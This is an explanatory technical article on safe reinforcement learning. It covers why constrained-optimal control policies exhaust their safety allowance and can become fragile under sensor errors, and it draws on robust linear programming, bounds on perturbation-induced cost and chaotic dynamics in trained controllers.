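# Why optimal policies for safety-constrained tasks can be fragile: performance optimality and robustness

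## Constrained tasks and what optimal, safe and robust mean

A car drives along a straight road between two boundary lines. It earns reward for the distance it covers and incurs a cost whenever it exceeds a speed limit or leaves its lane. Driving faster earns more reward, but above the speed limit it also incurs a cost. Safe reinforcement learning studies how to train controllers for such tasks. It adds the cost, and a ceiling on it, to ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error using only a reward signal. Researchers then usually look for the controller that earns the most reward under the ceiling. Engineers who want to deploy that controller also worry about whether it will stay under the ceiling when a sensor misreads or the road is slicker than the simulator assumed. Whether searching for the best controller makes this problem worse depends on what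 "optimal", "safe" and "robust" mean, and different authors use these words in different ways.

### The constrained decision problem

The car task is an existing benchmark. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) used it to train simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots. At each time step the car has a state, such as its position and velocity, and takes an action, such as a change of steering or throttle. It then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A policy maps what the controller observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The reward at each step is how much closer the car has come to a far-off target. The cost is one unit if the car is over a boundary line, plus one unit if it is over the speed limit.

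To score a whole run, one adds up the steps and gives later steps less weight. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, fixes how much less: the step at time t has weight γ to the power t. Liu and colleagues used γ = 0.995, so the last step of a 200-step run still has about 37 percent of the weight of the first. The reward return V_r of a policy is its expected discounted sum of rewards, and the cost return V_c is its expected discounted sum of costs. Both are averages over the chance in the car's motion, in the policy's own choices and in the starting state, which has a probability distribution μ₀. States, actions, transition probabilities, reward, cost, discount factor and starting distribution together make up a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. With a cost limit κ, the task is

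$$\max_{\pi}\; V_r^{\pi}(\mu_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^{\pi}(\mu_0)\le\kappa,$$

$$\text{where}\quad V_f^{\pi}(\mu_0)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}f_t\Big]\quad\text{for } f=r \text{ or } c.$$

A policy is feasible if its cost return is at most the limit κ. The constrained-optimal policy is the feasible policy with the highest reward return. Other policies may well have a higher reward return, but they all exceed the cost limit. Liu and colleagues call these policies tempting.

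Liu and colleagues set the cost limit κ to 5. When this limit applies to the discounted sum, as in the formula, a car can speed for the first five steps of every run if it incurs no further cost. It can speed for thirteen steps if they come at the end of a 200-step run, because later costs are discounted more. A car that speeds throughout the run accumulates a discounted cost of about 127.

Keeping reward and cost separate lets an engineer read the safety record directly and change the limit without redefining the task. A designer could instead drop the limit and subtract some multiple of the cost from the reward. Liu and colleagues object that the resulting number is hard to interpret and that finding the right multiple requires good knowledge of the task.

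### Three requirements that all go by the name of safety

A limit on the cost return is only one way to require a controller to be safe. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common formulations, three of which matter here.

An expected-cost limit, the requirement V_c ≤ κ from the formula above, bounds the average cost over runs. A limit on the probability of violation requires the car to stay inside a safe set of states for the entire run with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated risk. A hard rule forbids violations outright, so no trajectory the policy can produce enters an unsafe state (strictly, the usual formulation requires this with probability 1). Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) compare the expected-cost and probability versions in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* and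 point out that they are not equivalent.

An example shows how much they differ. Suppose each run lasts 200 steps, each bad step adds one unit of cost and, for simplicity, there is no discounting. The expected-cost limit is 5, and the tolerated probability of violation is 5 percent.

| What the policy does | Expected cost | Runs with a violation | Expected-cost limit (5) | Probability limit (5%) | Hard rule |
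|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds for 3 steps in every run | 3 | 100% | met | broken | broken |
| Leaves the lane for 50 steps in 4 runs out of 100 | 2 | 4% | met | met | broken |
| Leaves the lane for 150 steps in 4 runs out of 100 | 6 | 4% | broken | met | broken |
| Never speeds or leaves the lane | 0 | 0% | met | met | met |

The car that speeds in every run and the car that occasionally spends a quarter of a run outside its lane are both feasible in the CMDP sense. The constraint applies to an average, which can stay within the limit despite frequent small violations or rare large ones. Liu and colleagues note that the limit in their own formulation also applies over many runs, so a single trajectory may exceed it.

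Wachi and colleagues use a standard inequality to prove that the probability of any violation during a run is at most the expected number of violating steps. A limit of 5 on that number therefore guarantees nothing about the probability, which can never exceed 1. To guarantee a risk of at most 5 percent this way, the designer has to lower the limit to 0.05. This would reject the policy in the table's second row, whose expected cost is 2, even though it meets the probability limit. The inequality also requires undiscounted costs, because discounting reduces the weight of late violations. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers*, a 2022 paper on safe learning in unknown environments, argues that CMDP methods often struggle to bound the chance of reaching unsafe regions because they control it only indirectly.

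"With high probability" can refer to each time step or to the whole run, so readers should check which is meant. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks hard, probabilistic and soft constraints as three levels of safety, and its probabilistic level applies to each time step separately. Mestres and colleagues apply their probabilistic constraint to the whole run. If a car stays in its lane with probability 99 percent at each of 200 steps, and the steps are independent, it completes only about 13 percent of its runs without leaving the lane. Real violations tend to cluster, so the gap between the per-step and whole-run probabilities is usually smaller.

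The right requirement depends on what a violation does. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard rules where one violation is catastrophic, as in a collision, and soft limits where the system can recover, as after a minor speed overshoot. The car task includes both kinds of violation and adds them into one cost. Hard rules need accurate models, and Wachi and colleagues observe that stricter constraints usually mean less reward. An expected-cost limit of exactly zero becomes a hard rule, because costs are never negative and so no run can offset a violation in another.

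### Where errors enter, and how bad they are allowed to be

Everything so far assumes nominal conditions, meaning the model and inputs the policy was designed for. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of more than sixty tasks for testing policies outside those conditions, and it sorts disturbances by where they enter the system.

An observation perturbation is an error in the policy's input. If the car is 10 centimetres from the line but the sensor reads 30, the policy steers as it would at 30. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) distinguishes this kind of error from others because it leaves the true state and the environment unchanged. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that hits a wall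 because its GPS position is slightly wrong.

An action perturbation occurs one step later, when the policy receives the right state and issues the right command but the motors execute it slightly differently. A perturbation of the dynamics changes how the world responds, through ice on the road, a heavier load or a gust of wind. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022) makes the same distinctions for a small drone, with noise added to its state reading, to the thrust of its motors, or as a wind force on its centre of mass. Finally, the starting state may not follow the distribution μ₀ that the designer assumed. Both returns are averages over μ₀, so a policy can be feasible for cars that start in mid-lane and infeasible for cars that start at the edge, even if nothing else changes.

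These are different problems for a controller. If the car skids on ice and its sensors work, the next observation shows the skid and the policy can correct it. If the sensors are wrong, the policy's correction also depends on a wrong reading.

The size of an error and the way it varies also matter. Random error follows a distribution, for which Gu and colleagues offer Gaussian and bounded uniform noise as defaults. Worst-case error can take any value within a stated bound, and the analyst assumes the most harmful one. Suppose each sensor reading is wrong by the same amount, independently to the left or right with even odds. The probability of twenty consecutive errors to the left is about one in a million, but a worst-case analysis must account for them however unlikely they are. Authors often describe worst-case error as the work of an "adversary", though a miscalibrated sensor that always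 errs towards the line does the same damage as an attacker. The choice between random and worst-case error also affects which tools apply. Zhang and colleagues point out that the standard model for uncertain observations, the partially observable Markov decision process, assigns probabilities to readings and so cannot represent the worst case.

A nominal model can include noise, such as random gusts or sensor errors, and the optimal policy for that model will account for it. A perturbation is anything the designer left out of the model.

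### Robust safety

With these pieces the definition is short. Write ν for a rule that replaces each true state s with a reported state ν(s), and write π∘ν for the behaviour that results when policy π acts on the reports. A policy is robustly safe against observation perturbations of radius ε if

$$V_c^{\pi\circ\nu}(\mu_0)\le\kappa\quad\text{for every }\nu\text{ with }\|\nu(s)-s\|\le\varepsilon\text{ in every state }s.$$

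Liu and colleagues use this condition as the constraint in their robust training. In their experiments, the norm is the largest error in any one coordinate, and ε = 0.05 for the car. When ε = 0, the reported state must equal the true state, so the condition reduces to ordinary feasibility.

A policy is robust only to a particular kind and size of perturbation. Suppose a car instantly turns back towards the middle when its reading puts it within 30 centimetres of the line. If the position error is at most 20 centimetres, the car turns back with at least 10 centimetres to spare. If the error can reach 40 centimetres, the car may already have crossed the line. Ice is a different kind of perturbation, and the car can slide over the line even if its reading is perfect and it turns promptly. A policy that is robust at one radius is also robust at every smaller radius, because the larger set of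 errors contains the smaller, but it may not be robust at a larger one. If ε is large enough to cover every state, the observations carry no information, and the only robustly safe policies are those that stay within the limit whatever reading they receive, such as keeping the car parked.

Control engineers have long worked under the same restriction. Brunke and colleagues describe robust control as a method that guarantees stability for disturbances within a bound the designer specifies in advance, so the guarantee does not cover disturbances outside that bound.

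Robust safety also depends on the safety requirement used to define it. The formula above uses the expected-cost limit, so a robustly safe car may still leave its lane on some runs, even with perfect sensors. An engineer who needs a hard rule to hold despite sensor error has to put that rule in the definition.

### Why neither property implies the other

Constrained optimality and robustness do not imply each other. Optimality is determined by comparing policies for one task under one model, while robustness depends on how a single policy performs across a set of conditions, most of which that comparison does not include.

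Zhang and colleagues give a small example in which the optimal policy is not robust. Their environment has three states, each with its own best action. If an error makes the optimal policy observe the wrong state every time, it always chooses the wrong action and its total reward falls to zero. A policy that picks actions at random, with the same probabilities in every state, earns less under nominal conditions but loses nothing to the error because it ignores the observation. The error is severe, since it swaps whole states, and the example has no cost limit, so it proves only that an optimal policy can be fragile and a mediocre one robust. The parked car shows that a robustly safe policy can also perform poorly, since it stays safe under any misreading but earns no reward.

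A policy can also be both constrained-optimal and robustly safe at any ε. On some tasks, the best feasible policy takes the same action in every state, such as holding a steady throttle on a straight road, so observation errors cannot change what it does.

The claim that optimality itself makes a safety-constrained policy fragile therefore depends on a premise about constrained-optimal policies and doesn't follow from the definitions alone. Liu and colleagues supply the premise that the best policy's safety cost equals the allowed limit.

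## Why the best policy uses up its safety allowance

Using the whole safety allowance increases reward only if reward and safety conflict. If a car earns its highest possible reward at a legal speed, the speed limit changes nothing. But if speeding would earn more, a car that stays well below the limit gives up reward it could have earned within it. Liu and colleagues formalize this in two lemmas, the second of which is the premise of their fragility argument.

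### Tempting policies break the limit

Liu and colleagues plot every policy as a point on a plane, with its reward return on the horizontal axis and its cost return on the vertical. The cost limit is a horizontal line at height κ. Feasible policies lie on or below this line, and the constrained-optimal policy is the furthest right of these. Tempting policies lie even further right, and a task with at least one tempting policy is called a tempting task.

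Every tempting policy breaks the limit (Lemma 1). A tempting policy has a higher reward return than the constrained-optimal policy, which by definition has the highest reward return of all feasible policies, so a tempting policy can't be feasible.

The lemma follows almost directly from the definitions, but it has a consequence for sensor errors. If a misreading makes the optimal policy earn more reward than it would with correct readings, the car is in effect following a tempting policy, so it must be over the limit. Liu and colleagues base one of their attacks on this.

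### The optimum has no slack

Lemma 2 states that the optimal policy π* of a tempting task has a cost return of exactly κ. The proof again starts from the opposite assumption. Suppose π* has slack, so that its cost return C* is below κ, and let π′ be any tempting policy, whose cost return C′ is above κ by Lemma 1. Now build another policy that tosses a biased coin once, at the start of each run. With probability α it follows π′ for the whole run, and otherwise it follows π*. Its cost return is the weighted average of the two, and the following choice of α makes that average equal to κ:

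$$\alpha=\frac{\kappa-C^*}{C'-C^*}.$$

Since κ lies strictly between the two cost returns, α lies strictly between 0 and 1. The mixed policy is feasible. If R* is the reward return of π* and R′ that of π′, the mixture earns

$$R^*+\alpha\,(R'-R^*)\;>\;R^*,$$

because π′ earns more than π*. So π* was not the best feasible policy after all, and the assumption that it had slack was wrong.

Suppose a cautious policy has a reward return of 60 and a cost return of 1, a tempting policy has a reward return of 100 and a cost return of 11, and the cost limit is 5. The cautious policy leaves 4 units of its allowance unused. A mixing weight of (5 − 1)/(11 − 1) = 0.4 on the tempting policy uses them up and raises the reward return to 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 60 = 76.

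| Share of runs under the tempting policy | Cost return | Reward return | Slack below the limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 68 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 72 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 76 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 7 | 84 | over the limit |
| 1 | 11 | 100 | over the limit |

If the designer can mix only these two policies, the highest reward return within the limit is 76. Each extra unit of cost return allows 4 more units of reward return, so keeping one unit of slack lowers the maximum to 72.

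### The price of slack

The exchange rate of 4 is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint, usually written λ. It measures how fast the best achievable reward return grows as the limit rises. To find it, one replaces the limit with a charge for cost and gives each policy the score

$$V_r^{\pi}(\mu_0)-\lambda\,\big(V_c^{\pi}(\mu_0)-\kappa\big).$$

At λ = 3 the tempting policy scores 82 and the cautious one 72, so the penalty is too low to keep the car within its limit. At λ = 5 they score 70 and 80, so the cautious policy scores higher, and it leaves part of the allowance unused. At λ = 4 both score 76, and so does every mixture of them, including the one whose cost return is exactly 5.

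Complementary slackness, a general rule of constrained optimisation, requires λ multiplied by the slack κ − V_c to be zero at the optimum, so at least one of them must be zero. If a slightly higher limit would bring more reward, λ is positive, so the slack is zero and the optimal policy uses its whole allowance. If the optimal policy leaves some of its allowance unused, λ is zero and a slightly higher limit would bring no more reward.

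Some training methods search for λ directly. PPO-Lagrangian, which Liu and colleagues build their robust training on, improves the policy's score while adjusting λ using feedback from the cost return. In such methods, λ rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under, so training pushes an overcautious policy back towards the limit.

With more policies to choose from, the reward lost per unit of slack depends on how much slack the designer already keeps. If a moderate policy with a reward return of 85 and a cost return of 4 is added, the best policy under a limit of 5 mixes it with the tempting one, for a reward return of about 87. The first unit of slack lowers the reward by only about 2, because the designer can fall back on the moderate policy, but each further unit lowers it by about 8. Liu and colleagues show that the achievable pairs of returns form a convex set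 when mixing is allowed. Because the set is convex, each additional unit of slack lowers the reward by at least as much as the one before.

Lemma 2 shows that the optimal policy keeps no slack, but not how much reward would be lost by keeping a little. Where that loss is small, a designer can tighten the limit to get a safety margin.

### Where the premise fails

The argument does not apply to tasks without tempting policies. If the limit in the example rises from 5 to 15, the policy with a reward return of 100 becomes feasible and optimal, and it leaves 4 units of slack. Liu and colleagues exclude such tasks because ordinary reinforcement learning can solve them by maximising reward and ignoring the cost.

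The designer's choice of κ determines whether a task is tempting. Liu and colleagues write that a limit above the largest cost of a single step rules out temptation, but that threshold is too low when the limit applies to a discounted sum. Their car incurs at most 2 units of cost per step, yet it can exceed a limit of 5 many times over by speeding throughout a run. A discounted sum can reach the largest one-step cost divided by 1 − γ, which is 400 for the car. Only a limit at least that high guarantees that every policy is feasible.

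The proof of Lemma 2 also needs a policy that can toss a coin and remember the result, so Liu and colleagues add policies with this kind of memory to the set they consider. Without mixing, the lemma can fail. If a designer must pick either the cautious or the tempting policy and the limit is 5, the cautious one is optimal but leaves 4 units unused, even though a tempting policy exists.

Memory is unnecessary if a policy may randomise its action in every state. Both returns depend only on how often the car takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. One can compute these frequencies for the mixture and build a memoryless policy that picks actions in each state in the same proportions. This policy visits each state as often as the mixture does, so it has the same returns.

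Neural-network controllers are usually more restricted than this. The networks that Liu and colleagues train output the mean of a Gaussian distribution over actions, and a separate parameter sets the spread. Such a policy cannot split its probability between a hard left and a hard right without also putting probability on the actions in between, so Lemma 2 does not strictly cover it.

Liu and colleagues argue that the enlarged set of policies is often unnecessary. They write that in most environments, the achievable pairs of returns form a connected set. If some policies have a cost return below the limit κ and others above it, then some policy has a cost return of exactly κ. A connected set is plausible for neural networks, because small changes in the weights usually produce small changes in the returns.

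But a connected set guarantees only that some policy sits on the limit, and that policy need not be the best one. Suppose a designer can vary how aggressively a car drives. As the cost return climbs from 0 to 11, the reward return rises to 70 at a cost return of 2, dips to 65 at 5, and then climbs to 100 at 11. With a limit of 5, the optimum has a cost return of 2 and leaves 3 units unused, even though the curve has no gaps and a tempting policy exists. For the optimum to sit on the limit, the best reward available at each cost return must also keep rising until the limit.

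The limit and the equality in Lemma 2 both apply only to the average over runs. If every run of the cautious policy costs 1 and every run of the tempting policy costs 11, no run of their mixture costs 5. Six runs in ten stay well under the limit and four exceed it by 6 units.

The mixing argument also applies to a limit on the probability of violation, because that probability is an average over runs. If the cautious policy commits a violation in 1 percent of its runs and the tempting policy in 21 percent, a 5 percent limit allows a mixing weight of up to 0.2 on the tempting policy.

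Under a hard rule, by contrast, mixing in a policy that sometimes breaks the rule gains nothing, because using that policy for even a small share of runs breaks the rule too. An expected-cost limit of zero amounts to a hard rule. Every feasible policy then has a cost return of exactly zero, so the parked car and the fastest safe car both meet the limit with equality.

A policy can be at its safety limit without being fragile, as with the parked car, which is also robustly safe. But a policy at the limit has no room for any error that raises its cost return. How much an error raises the cost return, if at all, depends on how sensitive the policy is to its input.

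### Linear programs with slightly wrong data

Optimisation problems without learning or sensors show the same effect. A linear program chooses values for a set of variables to minimise a linear objective, subject to linear constraints. If a solution leaves slack in every constraint, a slight shift can improve the objective, so an optimum always lies on the boundary of at least one constraint. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, examined how small data errors affect the optimal solutions of 90 problems from NETLIB, a well-known collection of linear programs.

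In *Robust Optimization*, Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009) examine PILOT4, an optimization problem with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Constraint 372 requires a weighted sum of variables to be at least 23.387405, and the optimal solution makes the sum equal to that number to within machine precision. Most of the weights are figures such as 8.598819, which usually describe technological processes or forecasts. Ben-Tal and colleagues assume that such figures are accurate to three or four digits at best. If the true weights differ from the listed ones by up to 0.1 percent, the sum can fall short by as much as 450 percent of the required value.

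The violation is so large because big terms nearly cancel. At the optimum, one term with an exact coefficient contributes about 104,958 and the uncertain terms subtract about 104,935, which leaves the required 23.4. An error of 0.1 percent in the uncertain terms is about 105, or four and a half times that remainder.

Even independent random errors can badly violate the constraint. Ben-Tal and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of such errors, each of up to 0.1 percent. Half of the sets broke the constraint, and 18 percent broke it by more than 150 percent of the required value. We would expect about half to break a constraint with no slack, since each set of errors is as likely to lower the sum as to raise it.

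Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, describe extending this test to all 90 problems. They treated the coefficients of equality constraints as exact, along with any coefficient that is a fraction with a denominator of at most 100, and randomly perturbed the rest by up to 0.01 percent. In 13 problems, the nominal optimum broke some constraint by more than 50 percent of its right-hand side. In 6 of those, the violation exceeded 100 percent, and in PILOT4 it reached 210,000 percent, according to Ben-Tal and colleagues.

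The other 77 problems stayed below the 50 percent threshold, although their optima also lie on constraints. Some may have had smaller violations, and some of their active constraints may contain only exact coefficients. Even so, these results suggest that an active constraint produces violations as large as PILOT4's only when something else magnifies the error, as the cancellation of large terms does in that problem.

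Robust optimisation repairs such solutions by requiring each constraint to hold for every set of coefficients within the stated error. When Ben-Tal and Nemirovski used this method to protect the NETLIB solutions against errors of 0.1 percent, the objective never worsened by more than 1 percent, which means that using up the slack had improved it very little.

Slack worsens the objective more when the errors are larger. *Reducing conservatism in Robust Optimization* (Roos and den Hertog, 2017) reports from the same NETLIB study that 27 of the 90 optima severely break a constraint when coefficients can be off by 1 percent. Some of the robust solutions then worsen the objective by up to 10 percent. In extreme cases, no solution satisfies every constraint under every error.

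Roos and den Hertog also calculated how much partial protection worsens the objective. For some NETLIB problems, full protection against 1 percent errors worsens it by more than 4 percent, but protection against over half of that uncertainty worsens it by only 0.1 percent. Most of the loss therefore comes from the last part of the margin, as in the example with the moderate policy.

In an antenna design from Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's 2002 paper, even small errors cause a greater loss of performance. The optimiser chooses a weight for each of the antenna's 40 rings to minimise leakage at low angles while keeping the signal between 0.9 and 1 near the vertical. The optimal design has a peak leakage of 0.018. When the hardware reproduces each weight with a random error of up to 0.1 percent, the peak leakage rises to between 97 and 536, far above the intended signal. A robust design keeps it to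 about 0.065 under the same errors, but that is more than three times the optimal design's leakage without errors.

These results apply only partly to control tasks. The errors in NETLIB's coefficients are like a wrong model of the road, and the errors in the antenna's weights are like motors that execute commands imprecisely. In both cases the designer fixes every decision before the true values appear, so the solution cannot respond to them. A driving policy with working sensors, however, can correct some of these errors before they add up to a large cost.

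## How a small input error becomes a large violation

When a policy has no slack, an input error that pushes it over the safety limit may cause one extra step of speeding, or it may leave the car in a ditch for the rest of its run. The size of the violation depends on how close the policy runs to unsafe states, how much its actions change when its inputs change, and whether the dynamics dampen or amplify the effects of a wrong action.

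The table gives rough figures for the cost return that sensor errors add when these factors combine. Suppose a car incurs no cost when its sensors work, and sensor errors make it take a wrong action in 1 percent of its steps. Each step in an unsafe state costs 1 unit. With a discount factor of 0.99, a car that is unsafe at every step of an endless run has a cost return of 100.

| | Car recovers after one step | Car never recovers |
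|---|---|---|
| Every wrong action leads to an unsafe state | 1 | 50 |
| One wrong action in ten does | 0.1 | 9 |

The same 1 percent error rate adds between 0.1 and 50 units. A more sensitive policy takes more wrong actions, and if its error rate doubles to 2 percent, the figures in the top row rise to 2 and 67. Under a limit of 5, this car has 5 units of slack, which is enough if it recovers quickly but not if it never recovers.

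### Robust at the limit, fragile below it

Suppose a car runs on rails, so speeding is its only possible violation. At each step it drives at either a legal speed or a fast one, and each fast step earns the same bonus and adds 1 to the cost. Reward and cost depend only on the discounted number of fast steps, so every policy that exactly uses up the cost limit is constrained-optimal. One such policy uses no sensor input and picks the fast speed at random in 5 percent of its steps, for a cost return of 5. Sensor errors cannot change its actions, so it is robustly safe at every radius even though it has no slack.

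Another optimal policy drives fast at the start of each run until its position sensor shows that the car has used up the allowance, after about five steps. If the sensor lags by one step's travel, the car drives fast for one more step and its cost return rises to about 6. Without the lag, both policies have the same reward and cost returns, so a designer who judges them only by optimality has no reason to prefer the robust one.

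A policy can also be fragile when it has slack. In the cliff-walking example from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, a walker crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. The ten cells between those corners are a cliff. The walker loses one point of reward for each step and 100 for a fall. The shortest path takes 13 steps: one up, eleven to the right along the edge and one down. On this path, the walker never falls as long as every step goes where it intends, so it has slack if the limit is, say, 0.05 falls per crossing. The task isn't tempting, because no other path earns more reward.

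If each step has a 10 percent chance of going in a random direction, each of the ten edge cells carries a 2.5 percent chance of a fall, because one random step in four goes down. The start cell carries the same risk, because a step to the right from there also leads over the cliff. The chance of a fall is about 1 − 0.975¹¹, or 24 percent per crossing. A path one row higher takes 15 steps, and a walker in that row falls only if it strays down twice before getting back up. The risk on this path is about 3 percent, most of it from the start cell. If the designer had included the stray steps in the model, the longer path would have been optimal, since it loses two points of reward but avoids most of the chance of losing 100.

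Stray steps are errors in the action, but an error in the sensor reading can also send the walker over the cliff, even on the longer path. If the sensor reads one column too far to the right near the end of the crossing, the walker turns down one column early. On the shortest path, its first step down takes it over the cliff. On the longer path, the sensor still shows the goal's column after the first step down, so the walker takes a second step down and goes over the cliff.

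### What the fragility proof assumes

Liu and colleagues define an attack that replaces each sensor reading with whichever reading inside the perturbation radius leads the policy to collect the most reward. They prove in Proposition 1 that this maximum-reward attack always raises the cost return of an optimal policy, provided the perturbation set is large enough for the attacked policy to earn more reward than before. The result follows directly from Lemma 1, that every tempting policy breaks the limit.

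The argument depends mostly on that condition. The proposition doesn't show that there is a radius at which errors begin to raise the reward, or that any such radius is small. The car on rails has none, because it ignores its sensors. The proof also assumes that the misled behaviour belongs to the set of policies the designer optimised over. A small neural network fed wrong readings may behave in a way that no network of that size could produce from correct ones. That behaviour could in principle earn more reward and still stay within the limit.

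Even so, there is reason to expect small errors to matter more at a constrained optimum than at an unconstrained one. At an unconstrained peak the slope is zero, so a slight, smooth change in behaviour barely alters the reward, whereas at a constrained optimum the reward would keep rising if the limit allowed more cost. With the exchange rate of 4 from the earlier example, a slight change that adds 0.1 to the cost return can add about 0.4 to the reward return. If a policy's actions vary smoothly with its readings, and some shift in the readings pushes it towards more cost, even a tiny error in that direction breaks the limit.

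But under the same smoothness assumptions, the violation shrinks roughly in proportion to the sensor error. A small error causes a large violation only if the policy is very sensitive to its input (in the extreme case, its action jumps) or the dynamics amplify the resulting mistake.

Liu and colleagues also define a maximum-cost attack, which picks the readings that raise the cost return directly. Because the optimum has no slack, they conclude that this attack makes an optimal policy unsafe, again if the perturbation range is large enough.

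### How much cost the bounds allow

Two theorems by Liu and colleagues do put numbers on the damage, as upper bounds. Theorem 2 covers a policy that misreads a single state s once and sees correctly from then on. The cost return from that state rises by at most

$$2L\varepsilon\left(p_s C_m+\frac{\gamma C_m}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The perturbation radius ε limits the size of the misreading. The policy sensitivity L limits how much the policy's action probabilities change per unit of misreading, so Lε is the largest share of probability that can move from one action to another. C_m is the largest cost of a single step, and p_s is the probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step if the policy takes the worst possible action. The last term, γC_m/(1 − γ), is the cost return of being unsafe at every step after that.

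If L = 1, ε = 0.01, C_m = 1, γ = 0.99 and p_s = 0.1, the bracket is 0.1 + 99 = 99.1, and the bound is 0.02 × 99.1, or about 1.98. Liu and colleagues read the p_s term as a reason for a policy to keep its distance from unsafe states. The cliff-walking grid supports that advice, but the bound hardly depends on p_s. It is still 1.98 if p_s falls to 0, and only 2 if p_s rises to 1. Almost all of the bound comes from the assumption that one wrong action can make the car unsafe for the rest of the run.

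The sensitivity L also needs careful interpretation because it measures changes in the probabilities of actions, not in the actions themselves. A deterministic policy whose action varies smoothly with the reading has no finite L, because even a tiny change in the action moves all the probability from one action to another. For a Gaussian policy, L grows as the standard deviation shrinks. If the mean action moves by 1 unit per unit of input, L is about 1 at a standard deviation of 0.4 and about 10 at 0.04. A policy that becomes less random during training can therefore have a much worse bound even though the car drives almost the same way.

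Theorem 3 covers errors at every step of the run. It applies to any feasible policy with sensitivity L everywhere:

$$V_c^{\pi\circ\nu}(\mu_0)\le\kappa+2L\varepsilon C_m\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{4\gamma L\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\left(\max_s p_s+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The factors outside the middle bracket are the one-step bound at the worst state. The first term in the middle bracket, 1/(1 − γ), applies that bound at every step, which with discounting amounts to 100 steps. The second term accounts for the misled policy reaching states that the original policy seldom visits. With the same numbers, the first term contributes about 198 and the second about 785, so the theorem's bound on the increase in cost return is about 983, although no policy in this task can have a cost return above 100. The bound stays below 5 only if ε is under about 0.00023.

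Liu and colleagues call the bound tight because the added cost vanishes when ε or L goes to zero, but such a bound can still be far too high at other values. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use a stricter definition, under which a bound is tight only if some example reaches it. They study a classic result on how far a policy's return can change when the model of the environment is slightly wrong. The usual proof adds the same share of misplaced probability at every step, so the total soon exceeds 100 percent. Lobel and Parr instead track the share of probability that the errors have not yet affected. If each step diverts at most 1 percent of that share, at least about 37 percent of the probability is still unaffected after 100 steps.

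Their result also applies to sensor errors, because a policy that acts on a wrong sensor reading changes the probability of each next state, just as a wrong model does. The table compares the three bounds, using L = 1 and the other values above.

| ε | One misread state (Liu and colleagues) | Every state misread (Liu and colleagues) | Every state misread (adapted from Lobel and Parr) |
|---|---|---|---|
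| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.0005 | 0.10 | 11.9 | 4.8 |
| 0.001 | 0.20 | 27.7 | 9.1 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 983 | 50 |

At ε = 0.01 the improved bound is about 50, and an increase of less than 5 needs ε below about 0.0005. The tighter proof removes the impossible values but only doubles the error that a designer can tolerate. The bound can't be much tighter without further assumptions, because the car in the opening example that never recovers adds 50 units. A tighter bound for a particular car would have to use the fact that the car can steer back into its lane.

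These figures are upper bounds, so a high one does not show that a policy is fragile. The policy may be safe in a task where mistakes are easy to undo. But an upper bound that exceeds the largest possible cost is useless for certification.

### When the dynamics enlarge the error

If a car starts 1 centimetre off course and the error halves at every step, the car soon returns to its course. If the error instead grows by 5 percent per step, the car is 1.3 metres off course after 100 steps. The maximal Lyapunov exponent is the average rate at which a tiny gap between two trajectories grows or shrinks. When it is positive, the gap grows exponentially. If the trajectories also stay within a bounded region, the system is chaotic, and a small error in measuring its state makes its distant future unpredictable.

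Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured these exponents for neural-network policies in seven simulated control tasks. They trained policies with three standard methods, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), TD3 and Dreamer V3, and followed perturbations of 0.0001 for 1,000 steps. All three methods produced chaotic motion in the harder tasks, such as controlling a two-legged walker or a running cheetah. In simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, SAC and TD3 were stable but Dreamer V3 was still mildly chaotic.

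In one run, changing the walker's initial torso angle by 0.0005 degrees put it on a clearly different course after about 50 steps. Dreamer V3's exponent for walking was 0.16. At that rate, a gap doubles about every four steps and grows ten-thousandfold in under 60.

When Young and Pugeault replaced the trained policy with a controller that takes no action, small perturbations did not grow, so the amplification comes from the policy and the body acting together. But a walker that gets no commands presumably falls over and lies still, so the comparison doesn't show that good control has to be chaotic.

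The study is also only indirect evidence about safety. Its tasks have no cost limit, and Young and Pugeault measured reward. They perturbed the true state once, not the policy's reading of it. Still, one wrong reading leads to one wrong action, which puts the body in a slightly different state, and that difference then grows in the same way.

Discounting counteracts this growth because it gives less weight to later steps, where the gap is widest. Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, bound the effect of a small initial error on the return of a run. Let γ be the discount factor and K the largest factor by which a gap can grow in one step. If γK is below 1, the effect stays bounded however long the run lasts, but if γK is above 1, their bound grows exponentially with the length of the run. With γ = 0.99, the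 dividing line is growth of about 1 percent per step. At 0.5 percent growth, an error can change the return by at most about 200 times as much as it changes a single step's reward. At 5 percent, the bound is about 1,200 times after 100 steps and almost 60,000 times after 200.

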